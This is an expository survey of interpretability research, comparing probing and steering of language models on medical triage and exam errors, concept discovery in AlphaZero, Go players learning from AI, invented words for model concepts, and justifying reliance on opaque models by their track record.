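Information can appear weakly decodable because a probe has learned a shortcut. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes to predict an object's usual colour from a model's states. The right colour was among a probe's top ten predictions more than 82% of the time, but a control task showed that the probes were relying on how common each colour was in the data. In such a task, researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how well it does when there is nothing real to find.

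Even a probe that doesn't rely on shortcuts may find information that the model doesn't use. Each layer of a language model adds to the state instead of replacing it, so details of a message can survive to the last layer even if no later computation depends on them. Other information in the state does affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that a model's internal confidence is one example. Researchers can distinguish used from unused information only by intervening on the state.

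Steering can also fail if later layers cancel it or if it comes too late. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, cites 2026 work that found circuits that counteract steering, and a 2025 finding that steering stops working once a model has committed to a line of reasoning.

### Four attempts to fix a triage model

Basu and colleagues tried four methods of getting two models to catch hazards they had missed. One, Steerling-8B, caught 51 of the 144 hazards. It passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and engineers can overwrite how active each concept is. For each case, the team chose the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed hazards and set that activity to various levels.

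The team used the other three methods on Qwen, which had the near-perfect probe and caught 65 hazards. In the first, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's states, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards. The remaining two, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same. Both push the state from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones, and differ mainly in the layer and how the team chose it.

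| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
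| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

(The Steerling figures cover only the cases that the physician wrote.)

Basu and colleagues tried setting Steerling's hazard concepts to different fixed levels. Switching them off worked best, which makes little sense if the concepts mean what their labels say. Switching off random concepts worked about as well, so they conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. They also found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the named concepts probably contributed very little to the computation.

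The separator vector at strength 10 had the best result, a net gain of 15 hazards, but it left 60 of the 79 uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, though, the random direction made things worse, so the vector probably carries some relevant information.

The sparse autoencoder's two zero results are harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But changing random features also had no effect on any output, whereas random pushes elsewhere in the same model flipped 14 verdicts. Passing a state through an imperfect autoencoder would normally change at least a few replies. The paper describes no test of whether this edit reached the model, so a software fault could explain the zeros equally well.

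### How large the gap really is

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen knows and what it does. They subtract the model's sensitivity (0.451) from the probe's AUROC (0.982), but these are different measures. Sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the pair-ranking score used for probes so far, and it doesn't depend on any one cut-off. A model that called every message hazardous would have a sensitivity of 1 and an AUROC of 0.5.

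For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the sensitivity and the share of harmless cases the model does not flag. For Qwen that is (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or about 0.65, so the AUROC gap between the probe and the model is about 0.33. The probe was also more accurate, getting about 96% of cases right, compared with 70% for the model.

Part of even that smaller gap comes from how the team scored the replies. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that recommended the same thing in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised the model's measured sensitivity to 0.729, which leaves 39 missed hazards instead of 79. Basu and colleagues report this in an appendix and say that it doesn't bias the estimated effects of steering. That seems wrong, because the model had caught at least 40 of the 79 "missed"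 hazards, so the steering direction from missed to caught partly reflected a difference in phrasing. Some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording.

The mix of sources inflates the probe's score too, since 132 of the 200 messages that a physician wrote were hazards, against only 12 of the 200 real ones. To see by how much, take the classifier that merely ranks written messages above real ones. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case:

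| Hazard | Harmless case | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| written | real | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | right |
| written | written | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | tie |
| real | real | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | tie |
| real | written | 12 × 68 = 816 | wrong |

If a tie counts as half, the classifier scores (24,816 + 5,616) / 36,864 = 0.83, although it uses no medical knowledge. It would also get 80% of the cases right, more than Qwen does.

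The appendix gives the model's verdicts for each source separately, but not the probe's. The same table still limits how much the source can explain. A score of 0.982 means that the probe misranked about 660 pairs. If all the errors were between written cases, it would still have ranked about 93% of those pairs correctly, so it must have learned more than which source a case came from. If they were all between real messages, it would have ranked only 71% of those pairs correctly. A clinic receives real messages, and the study shows little about how well the probe does on them.

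Results in the appendix also suggest that the probe needed little of the model's processing. At the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, a probe classified 382 of the 400 cases correctly, compared with 385 at the best layer. The team averaged the states over all the words in a message, so the first-layer probe received something close to a tally of the words used. Almost any classifier would probably flag a message containing words for an overdose as hazardous. If so, the probe's accuracy mostly shows that the information is in the text, and we can't conclude that the model identified the danger and then failed to act on it.

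Basu and colleagues tested the separator vector on the same 65 caught and 79 missed hazards they had used to compute it. Each case therefore contributed to its own correction, and new patients would probably benefit less. They held out the case being tested only when choosing concepts for Steerling. They also report how steering affected the hazards but not how it affected the 256 harmless messages. Steering that made the model recommend a doctor more often would correct some missed hazards but also cause false alarms, and readers can't tell from the published figures how many.

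None of this excuses the methods' poor results, since testing on reused cases should have made those results look better. But the experiment is only weak evidence that a model can contain nearly perfect information that engineers cannot use.

### The same failure with better controls

Liu's experiment has stronger controls but a much weaker probe. It uses medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B gets right in most of ten attempts but gets wrong in some of its longer chains of reasoning. The probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

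Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model's internal states on 1,273 questions. None reliably raised accuracy, and steering along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general lowered it by 12.1 points. A software fault is unlikely to explain these results, because steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in three runs that Liu examined closely, and the same code could change how often the model refused requests. Each test could easily have missed a small benefit, but it's unlikely that all 29 did.

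Correction may fail because the error signal overlaps with the model's ordinary computation. About 88% of the direction that marks these errors also marks wrong answers in general. Removing the direction from the model's states lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Timing may also matter, because the signal appears only as the error develops. A probe applied to the states before the model began its answer did barely better than chance (54.4%).

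A small trained network that altered the states more flexibly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. Liu calls this result preliminary, but it suggests that the failure is partly due to simple pushes rather than to steering in general.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

More generally, the direction that best detects something may not be the best one to push along. Suppose a state has only two numbers. The first is the hazard (1 if present, 0 if not) plus some noise, such as the length of the message, and the second is the noise alone. A long harmless message gives (3, 3) and a short hazardous one gives (2, 1), so the first number alone ranks the harmless message as more hazardous. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which always recovers the hazard value, here 0 and 1.

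To make the model treat the harmless message as hazardous, an engineer should change (3, 3) to (4, 3), the state that a hazardous message of that length would produce. Pushing the state along the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (4, 2) instead. This raises the probe's confidence that the message is hazardous, but it also changes the number for length, and later layers may respond to that change in many ways. The right direction is (1, 0), the difference between the average hazardous state and the average harmless state.

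In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this idea on three language models. They compared directions between the best probe and the difference of averages, at strengths that equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and positive or negative sentiment, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of averages in every model. The best truthfulness probes ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, but steering along them had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages.

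This can't fully explain the triage results, because Basu and colleagues already used a difference of averages. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes another obstacle, which arises when a model turns its states into words. In four models, a probe distinguished made-up names from real ones perfectly, but pushing along the probe's direction made the models invent *more* about the made-up names. According to the paper, a mechanism that copies the name into the answer drowned out the signal that the name was fake.

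The largest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford. It tested how well various methods detect a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a text and how well they make a model write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. A language model graded the resulting replies from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

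| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of averages were equally good at detection, but the probe steered less than half as well. When the researchers used labelled texts to pick the sparse-autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection improved enormously and steering got slightly worse. Prompting, which requires no access to the model's states, steered best of all. (A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, another sign that probes often find what is plain in the text.)

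Orgad and colleagues cite this benchmark when they ask researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones. It may be somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features more carefully and came close to the fine-tuning result on the same benchmark. They also found that features chosen by interpretability alone were surprisingly good at producing what their labels described. So better decoding can sometimes bring better control. But writing a prompt that stops errors nobody has identified is much harder than writing one that asks for the Golden Gate Bridge.

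### Control without correct decoding

If engineers can change a model without having decoded it correctly, decoding isn't necessary for control either. The older evidence comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts in GPT-J. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which meant scrambling the model's representation of the subject, say Paris, so that the model no longer completed "Paris is located in" correctly, and then restoring the original states a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They then overwrote the fact at various layers and measured how well each edit worked.

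Tracing did little to show where edits would work best. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are a little less striking than they look, because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, for which success varied more, and tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer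 can override what is stored at another. They think tracing answers a different question from where to intervene, not that it is wrong.

Nadaf found a more direct case of control without decoding. A *function vector* is the average difference between a model's states when it has seen worked examples of a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense, and its states when it hasn't. Adding the vector to the state for a bare word steers the model to perform the task. Nadaf tried 12 tasks on six models and also looked for the right answer in the unsteered states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to its intermediate layers. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked although the lens didn't find the answer at any layer. In only 3 did the lens find the answer when steering failed. A more powerful probe found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, but no decoder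 he tried found it in the other 5.

The vector seems to determine which task the model performs, so the answer need not be anywhere in the states beforehand. The engineer knows what the vector is for because she chose the examples, but she hasn't decoded how it works. When Nadaf translated the vectors into words, the result was gibberish, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time.

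Other results point the opposite way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering works better for concepts that a model's own output stage can read from its intermediate states, with a correlation of about 0.64 across concepts in three models. The output stage could easily read which continent a place is on, and steering raised the probability of the desired answer by 77 percentage points. It could barely read whether a number is odd or even, and steering hardly changed the probability. In Liu's similar check on the exam errors, a probe recognised them 81.5% of the time and the output stage only 58.6%, so this theory would predict that steering fails there, as it did.

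Nadaf's two measures agreed in 59 of the 72 combinations, so his exceptions don't refute a correlation. The logic puzzles of Villuri and colleagues fit the pattern, because the verdict was already visible in the model's output scores and moving one cut-off repaired most of the failure. The kind of decoding probably matters. An engineer has a much better chance of changing the model with information that its own later stages can read than with information that only an outside probe can read, which may be of little use.

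### Using the probe as an alarm

A probe that can't be used to repair a model may still be useful to someone who doesn't need to repair it. Basu and colleagues propose running the probe alongside the model as an independent monitor that flags cases for human review. A nurse can then reread a flagged message and decide for herself. She only needs the flags to be reliable, so she can act on the same knowledge that an engineer can't use to repair the model.

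Among the 200 real messages, Qwen's replies caught 3 of the 12 hazards and raised 18 false alarms. A monitor that caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless messages would catch about 11 hazards and raise about 19 false alarms. The nurse would then read about 30 messages instead of 200. That would clearly help, but nobody has shown that the triage probe is this good on real messages.

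Shortcuts are also a danger for a monitor. If the probe partly learned one physician's way of writing up emergencies, it will miss patients who describe theirs differently. If a simple count of words works as well as the probe, the clinic can use that instead of looking inside the model.

Liu tested the idea on the exam questions and found a modest benefit. A probe that predicted whether an answer was correct ranked 61% of pairs correctly, against 57% for the best of five simpler measures of uncertainty. When the model withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The model's stated confidence ranked slightly more pairs correctly (63.5%), but asking for it made the model's answers worse. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) similarly found that, in six models that write computer code, probes could detect correct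 answers but had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence, and steering did not reliably help.

The engineer can also use the probe to choose between the model's answers instead of changing how the model produces them. Liu had the model answer each question ten times and kept the answer the probe rated highest. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points, far more than any of the 29 pushes did. But taking the most common of the ten answers raised it by 7.4 points and required no decoding.

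Sadeghi and Becker tried to make models signal their own likely errors by steering them towards "I don't know" on trivia questions. The steering rarely turned wrong answers into right ones, even on questions the model sometimes got right, but it did make the models decline to answer more often. The share of questions declined rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, for errors the model made inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points for errors it repeated almost every time. Their probe also flagged the inconsistent errors 21 to 32 points more often than the repeated ones. A person who reviews only flagged answers would therefore miss many of the errors that a model makes most consistently.

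## Learning what a machine knows from examples

People can try to learn from a model's examples instead of correcting the model. Chess is a good test because machines have played far better than people for decades, and trying new positions quickly shows whether someone has learned anything. A team from Oxford and Google DeepMind ran such a test with four of the world's best players and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The players seem to have picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas, although nobody, including the researchers, could fully put those ideas into words.

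### Knowledge that only machines have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write M for what a machine knows and H for what people know. M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Their standard example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. AlphaGo won the game.

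*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but the lower accuracy could also mean that the same concepts are there in a form the probe can't read.

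M−H is probably less neatly divided into separate items than the notation suggests. Schut and colleagues exclude sheer calculating power from superhuman knowledge but include new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas. They also concede that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will make it resemble old ones. Much of M−H in chess may therefore consist of unfamiliar judgments about when familiar considerations matter.

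### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has a network that proposes moves for a position and estimates who is winning. Its search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and assume that it corresponds to a list of coefficients, v, like those of a linear probe. They look for a v that gives the preferred line a higher score than a rejected one at every step:

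minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its state after t moves of the rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, ignoring their signs. Minimising it leaves most of them at zero, which makes v *sparse*. The problem is *convex*, meaning that it has no false bottoms in which standard software could get stuck. (As printed, a v made entirely of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so the software presumably also enforces some minimum gap.)

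Suppose that the states contain only three numbers and that each line lasts two moves:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) | (0, 2, −3) |
| After move 2 | (1, 6, 3) | (4, 4, 2) | (−3, 2, 1) |

If the gap has to be at least 1, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which ignores the first and third numbers. At both steps, the preferred line has more of whatever the second number represents. When AlphaZero seems to prefer a line because it avoids something, the team reverses the inequality.

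AlphaZero's real states have 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers the team searched, so a vector v can easily fit a single position by accident. Schut and colleagues say that many of their vectors apply to only one position or represent concepts people already have. To improve the odds, they compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other. They kept only positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move, reasoning that AlphaZero had learned whatever mattered there late in its training.

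### Teachability and novelty as filters

The team then discarded candidates that could not be taught. For each candidate, they collected *prototypes*, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the conditions for that candidate. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

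After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student played positions of that kind as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of its original training. Students that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. That is good for teaching, but it makes it harder to say that they learned one particular concept, since positions that were simply better lessons would have had the same effect.

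Whether a concept can be taught also depends on the learner, much as whether it is explicit depends on the reader. The student shared AlphaZero's design and had already been through part of its training. A grandmaster has neither advantage, so a person may be unable to learn a concept that passes this filter.

For novelty, the team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and recorded the main directions in which the states varied. They then tried to rebuild each v from the same number of directions of either kind:

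novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they allowed, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters. The novelty test depends on which positions arise in human games, not on what the players are thinking, so an idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use could count as new.

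### What the grandmasters learned

All four players had held world titles. Each first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave no written explanation and never said which concept a puzzle belonged to.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which makes up for the seemingly wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of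 four new ones afterwards.

The journal article gives the number of puzzles each player solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The gain of 6 percentage points printed in the journal also fits 16 puzzles, so the total of 15 may be a misprint. With either total, that player solved one more puzzle than before.

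The players gained 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, or 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues call this statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, no set of changes that fits those counts and adds up to 11 has a standard error below about 0.32. The gain might still be more than luck, but the evidence for that is weak. If each of the ten scores that changed had been as likely to fall as to rise, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18.

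Besides luck, differences between the puzzles used before and after could explain the improvement. The team assigned the puzzles at random, but four per concept are too few to even out their difficulty. A player who missed all twelve puzzles in the first round also had good reason to distrust natural-looking moves in the last, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but a control group would have been better. The team had one for its artificial students, and could have shown some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the chosen concepts taught the players more than random positions would have.

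A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero evaluates moves very well, but a different move of nearly equal value would have counted as a failure. The researchers did not measure whether the players went on to win more games.

Grandmasters failed to learn some of the concepts. The preprint describes one such case in a subsection that the journal's main text leaves out. Schut and colleagues say overthinking is one factor that may have affected scores. A player who has come to expect strange answers might well reject an obvious move that is correct. But with so few puzzles, one or two bad guesses are enough to make a concept look unteachable. In the journal abstract, Schut and colleagues appropriately call the human study "preliminary" and its result a proof of concept.

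### Whether this counts as decoding

The researchers extracted enough from AlphaZero to sort new positions, by running it on each one and checking whether the conditions for v held, but they could not say what v stood for. Their best description of the concept in the bishop puzzle is that it "seems to exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses" for longer-term ends, which would fit a lot of strong chess. They warn that their explanation may not capture the concept's depth and that it may be unclear what its puzzles have in common. They also drew a graph showing which familiar concepts it tends to occur with, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but those links don't define the concept.

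Nobody has decoded the concept so far, but the players learned from AlphaZero's lines rather than from v. The lines were in ordinary chess notation, and the players could play through and check them. One player explained that a quiet queen move stops an enemy knight, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance that is "not natural". So the players understood the reasons for a particular plan at least some of the time, though they may not have stated what several plans have in common.

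If the players did absorb that, they have tacit knowledge of something the researchers have not managed to state either. They may instead have worked out a rough rule they could explain, such as "consider bringing pieces back from the attack". Researchers could find out by having each player coach a colleague who hasn't seen the puzzles. If the colleague improves from the coaching alone, the player can state a useful part of what she learned. If the colleague improves only after seeing the puzzles, the improvement comes from the examples rather than the coaching.

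### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players took part in a much larger, unplanned version of this experiment, in which nobody had to find concepts inside a network first. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo appeared.

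The timing suggests that they learned from using such programs and not merely from hearing about AlphaGo's victory. In research summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play stayed roughly level until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, whereas their peers with access did. (Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

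A simpler explanation for the improvement is that players copied the program. *Hybrid social learning* notes that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games, the program's choices matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep increase after 2017. A professional can memorise the openings the program plays most often without learning anything that carries over to a new position. The 2023 study found that players made more novel moves as well as better ones, and it concludes that the machine's innovations prompted people to innovate further. But a move that is new in the records of human games could still have come directly from a player's preparation with the program.

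The grading also favours people who imitate programs, because a program does the grading. This matters less than it might, because the programs are much stronger than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. With that gap, a person would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand, so a move the program grades highly is usually a good move.

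The Go records are therefore better evidence than the chess study that people can gain from a machine's knowledge without specialists decoding its internal states. They are weaker evidence of what people gained, because they show players' moves but not their reasoning. Many players may have worked out for themselves why the program chose a move, and others may just have remembered that it did.

Both games also protect learners in a way that most work doesn't, because opponents will punish a bad habit picked up from a program. A doctor who studied hundreds of patient messages alongside the triage probe's scores might learn to recognise danger, or only to recognise how one physician writes up emergencies. Either way, she would have learned what the probe had learned, but she couldn't tell which it was unless she also found out what happened to the patients.

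### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had puzzles but no name for what the puzzles had in common. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need such names. Chess players talk about forks and pins because explaining each idea from scratch would take too long, and names for a machine's ideas should save time in the same way. A useful word can't be so precise that it rarely applies or so broad that it conveys nothing. A new word also guards against wishful thinking, because researchers who call a signal in a network "sentiment" tend to assume that it matches the human notion. An invented label reminds them that it may not.

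Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, if necessary at length, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. People can make "houseboat" from the word "house", which they could hardly do with a paragraph about houses. That is a good case for the convenience of new words, but people still have to learn what the words mean from a description or examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and say that new words work best for ideas just beyond what a learner already grasps.

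One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Researchers adjust only the numbers that represent this word, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. To capture a concept of the machine's own, they had Gemma, a small Google model, score several of its answers to each question, then trained a word for whatever set the high-scoring answers apart. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusively and scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, it often refused to answer, and it scored those results 3.2. The gap is small, and Gemma was scoring its own answers. The trial also shows little about learning, because anyone could have seen from the scores that Gemma rates refusals low.

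Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple traits, such as flattery, wrong answers and brevity. They then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word with the model's description to see whether the model still behaved the same way. On average, the trained words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. Descriptions that a second model compiled from the first model's answers moved it 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms moved it 39%.

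Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for an invented word that meant "answer in a single sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini, a larger model that had never seen the invented word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. People can use "lack" to get shorter answers, although no English speaker could say why it works. A description can therefore pass this test and still mislead a human reader.

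The researchers picked all seven traits beforehand from human ideas, so the experiment shows that a model can describe something people already knew. Getting a usable description of something they didn't know would be harder and more relevant to M−H. Later work has mostly used new words to teach or control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares them with retraining as a way of steering a model. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new words from written definitions, so people are passing knowledge to the machine. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties an unwanted trait to a new word during training and removes the word before anyone uses the model.

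Testing the idea on people need not be expensive. Researchers could repeat the chess study with two groups, one given puzzles labeled with invented names that show which puzzles belong together, and the other given the same puzzles without names. If the first group did better on new positions, the names would have helped, even if nobody could define them.

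## Relying on a model because of its track record

People can also use a machine's answers without learning anything from it. If a model has been right often enough, its record may justify acting on its next answer, even if nobody knows how the model reached it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of reliance for computer simulations. A simulation runs through far more steps than a person could inspect, so if people had to check every step, they could never have good grounds for believing the result. Their answer, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of Goldman's examples is an espresso machine. A good cup today is more likely to be followed by another tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one produced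 it by luck.

Goldman doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want researchers to give reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- *Verification and validation*: checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements.
- *Robustness*: checking whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, put its peak at nearly the same time, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill.
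- *A history of successes and failures* with the same techniques.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider fairly weak by itself.

Engineers can verify the program that trains a network, but they have no equations for what the network should have learned. They therefore have to rely more on validation and past results.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning but warns that a good score isn't enough. His example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. (Durán takes this to mean it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, which isn't what AUROC measures.) He denies that such a score could justify believing that a particular person is a criminal.

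He seems right about that, but the record itself gives a good reason for doubt. About 40% of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted. Suppose the network catches 90% of criminals and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a set like that one, 86% of the people it flags are criminals, but in a crowd where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only 8% are. The network might also have learned some difference in how the two groups' photographs were taken, in which case its record would not be evidence about faces.

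### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Some ethicists defend opaque models by pointing to ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, regulators should approve a model as they would a drug, for the specific tasks on which it has been tested.

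That is a strong argument against demanding an explanation every time. But a randomised drug trial shows that giving the drug causes an improvement, whereas a test of a model's accuracy shows only that its predictions match what happened. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The scores were accurate because hospitals typically sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. A doctor who kept asthmatics out of intensive care because of their low scores would have withheld the treatment that made those scores accurate.

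The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weight on asthma they could see and change. A trial in which doctors acted on the network's scores might also have revealed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk. So a model's track record of predicting an outcome doesn't necessarily show how well it will guide decisions that change that outcome.

### An opaque detector in routine use

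During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and removes those that might turn into cancer. Many clinics now run a detector that marks suspicious spots on the screen without giving reasons. The usual measure of success is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth.

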